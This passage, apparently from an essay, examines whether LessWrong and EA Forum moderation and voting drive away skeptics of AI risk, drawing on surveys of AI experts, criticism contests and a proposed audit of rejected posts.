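The biggest problem is that the user counted only the people who had been limited. Suppose that 950 of a site's 1,000 active commenters are worried about AI and 50 are skeptical, and moderators limit 10 of the worried people and 5 of the skeptics. The list of limited users would include twice as many worried people as skeptics, but the moderators would have limited about 1% of the worried commenters and 10% of the skeptics. Judging whether that was unfair would also require knowing whether the skeptics' comments were worse.

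### Critics who leave

A critic can follow every rule, never receive a limit and still decide that posting isn't worth it. A LessWrong user told the moderators that more than one excellent critic of AI pessimism had cut back because they found participating grueling and unrewarding. In this user's view, readers hold pessimistic posts to a lower standard and let prominent pessimists be ruder. Each critic who leaves makes the site less rewarding for the next one. The user thought LessWrong was becoming a meeting place more for people worried about AI than for people interested in reasoning.

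A member of the team agreed that this was the default direction and that the team should probably do more about it. When choosing posts to promote, the team already favors new authors and people who bring new perspectives. The team member asked for the names of the critics who had cut back, to judge how large the loss was.

Users suggested adding agreement votes to LessWrong posts. LessWrong has them only for comments, while the EA Forum has them for posts too. One user argued that people feel a strong urge to cheer or boo, and that a separate vote would absorb it and leave karma to measure quality. The team member didn't want a single number to stand for agreement with a long post that makes many claims. But karma already gives each post a single number, and it is the only vote available to readers who merely disagree with the post.

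Voters on these forums have never clearly told newcomers how to disagree and still get upvotes. One user who knows machine learning contrasted this with peer review, which can also make a field insular, but where an author with a shocking result knows roughly what evidence reviewers will want. The user thought LessWrong's team sincerely wanted dissent, but that nobody had written enough tutorials to make it easy.

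### Separate communities

Much of the separation between people worried about AI and other AI researchers has nothing to do with forum moderators. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased systems. They studied 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one group, and about 5% of the papers provided over 85% of the links between the two.

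These researchers published at the same conferences, and forum moderators had no say in whom they wrote papers with. If the two groups stay apart there, an open invitation to post on LessWrong probably wouldn't bring them together. The study measures who works with whom, so it can't show whether the groups read each other's arguments.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. This is one of the first things a LessWrong reader learns. Still, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

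In Field's survey, the experts who were least worried about AI risk knew the fewest AI safety concepts. Hearing the arguments may make people worry. Or people who find the subject silly may not read about it, in which case explaining the terms to them would change few minds. Field surveyed everyone only once, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

Either way, a rule that newcomers must deal with earlier discussion is hardest on experts like these, because roughly four out of five of them would have to learn the vocabulary before they could write the kind of first post that LessWrong's moderators want. Some may know the idea under another name, but a moderator working through a queue could easily miss that.

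Other critics choose to publish elsewhere. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, which appeared on the EA Forum, recommends academic journals because they apply more rigor and scrutiny than blogs and forums. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who advised people with ideas about AI safety to "publish, publish, publish", and the philosopher David Thorstad, who criticizes effective altruism on his own blog. The essay suggests that anything that gets a person outside effective altruism's "filter bubble" will help. Belrose and Pope, Barnett's company and titotal also keep the main copies of their work on their own sites. Critics who do this control the text and can reach people who don't read LessWrong, but the community they are criticizing may not notice.

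### Paying people to disagree

Effective altruist organizations have offered money for criticism. In 2022 the EA Forum hosted a contest for criticism of the movement, which drew 341 entries and awarded prizes to 31. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. The entry warning about crypto billionaires, which ConcernedEAs later praised, did not win a prize.

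In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest with $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which had scored a respectable 206 on LessWrong. The essay disputes the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behavior, as human abilities supposedly outran the goals evolution had given us. Another winner, David Wheaton, argued that AI trained by current methods has less than a 1% chance of turning out deceptive. Most of the other winning essays also gave reasons to expect advanced AI to be less dangerous or to arrive later.

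This is strong evidence that the field's largest funder wanted to hear from skeptics. A prize can also pay outsiders for the days they need to learn the literature, which moderation can't do. But the pay is uncertain. The 2022 contest gave out a little over $100,000, an average of somewhat more than $300 per entry, which is much less than most professionals would charge for a week's work. People who already knew the arguments could enter with little extra work, and several of the AI contest's winners were already well known on the forums.

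The contest organizers also chose the questions and the judges. Open Philanthropy asked about probabilities, which suits a critic who puts the risk at 1% better than it suits one who thinks that putting numbers on it is meaningless. Once a contest ends, critics go back to posting under the ordinary rules.

### An audit that could settle it

LessWrong publishes the posts it rejects, so outsiders could test whether moderators treat skeptics unfairly when screening new users. They would collect new users' first posts about AI risk, both accepted and rejected, except those rejected as AI-generated. They would then delete names, scores and moderators' notes, and ask one group of readers to mark each post as skeptical, worried or neither.

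A second group would rate the quality of the argument. These raters would see which side a post took, and people tend to find arguments for their own view more convincing. Half of the raters should therefore be skeptics and half should be worried about AI, and each half should include some machine learning researchers who have never used the forums. The study should report each half's results separately. If even the worried raters thought that moderators had rejected skeptical posts as good as the accepted posts that expressed worry, the moderators would have a hard time explaining those rejections.

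Suppose moderators reject 70% of worried posts and 80% of skeptical posts of the same quality. The audit would need about 300 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard. If three people each spent ten minutes rating every post, the work would take 300 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $15,000, less than a third of Pope's prize.

The same ratings could test Arnold's account of the voting. If Arnold is right, then among accepted posts, good skeptical ones should score at least as well as good worried ones, and mediocre skeptical ones should score worse than mediocre worried ones. The researchers could then see how many writers in each group were still posting a year later. If moderators treated both groups the same but skeptics left sooner, the votes and replies would be the more likely cause.

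A sample of submissions leaves out people who never submitted anything. Learning about them would require asking researchers at a machine learning conference whether they had ever wanted to answer an argument on LessWrong, and what stopped them. Most might say they had never thought of it. If a large share said they expected moderators to reject them or readers to pile on, the forums' reputation would be keeping out critics whom moderators might have let in.
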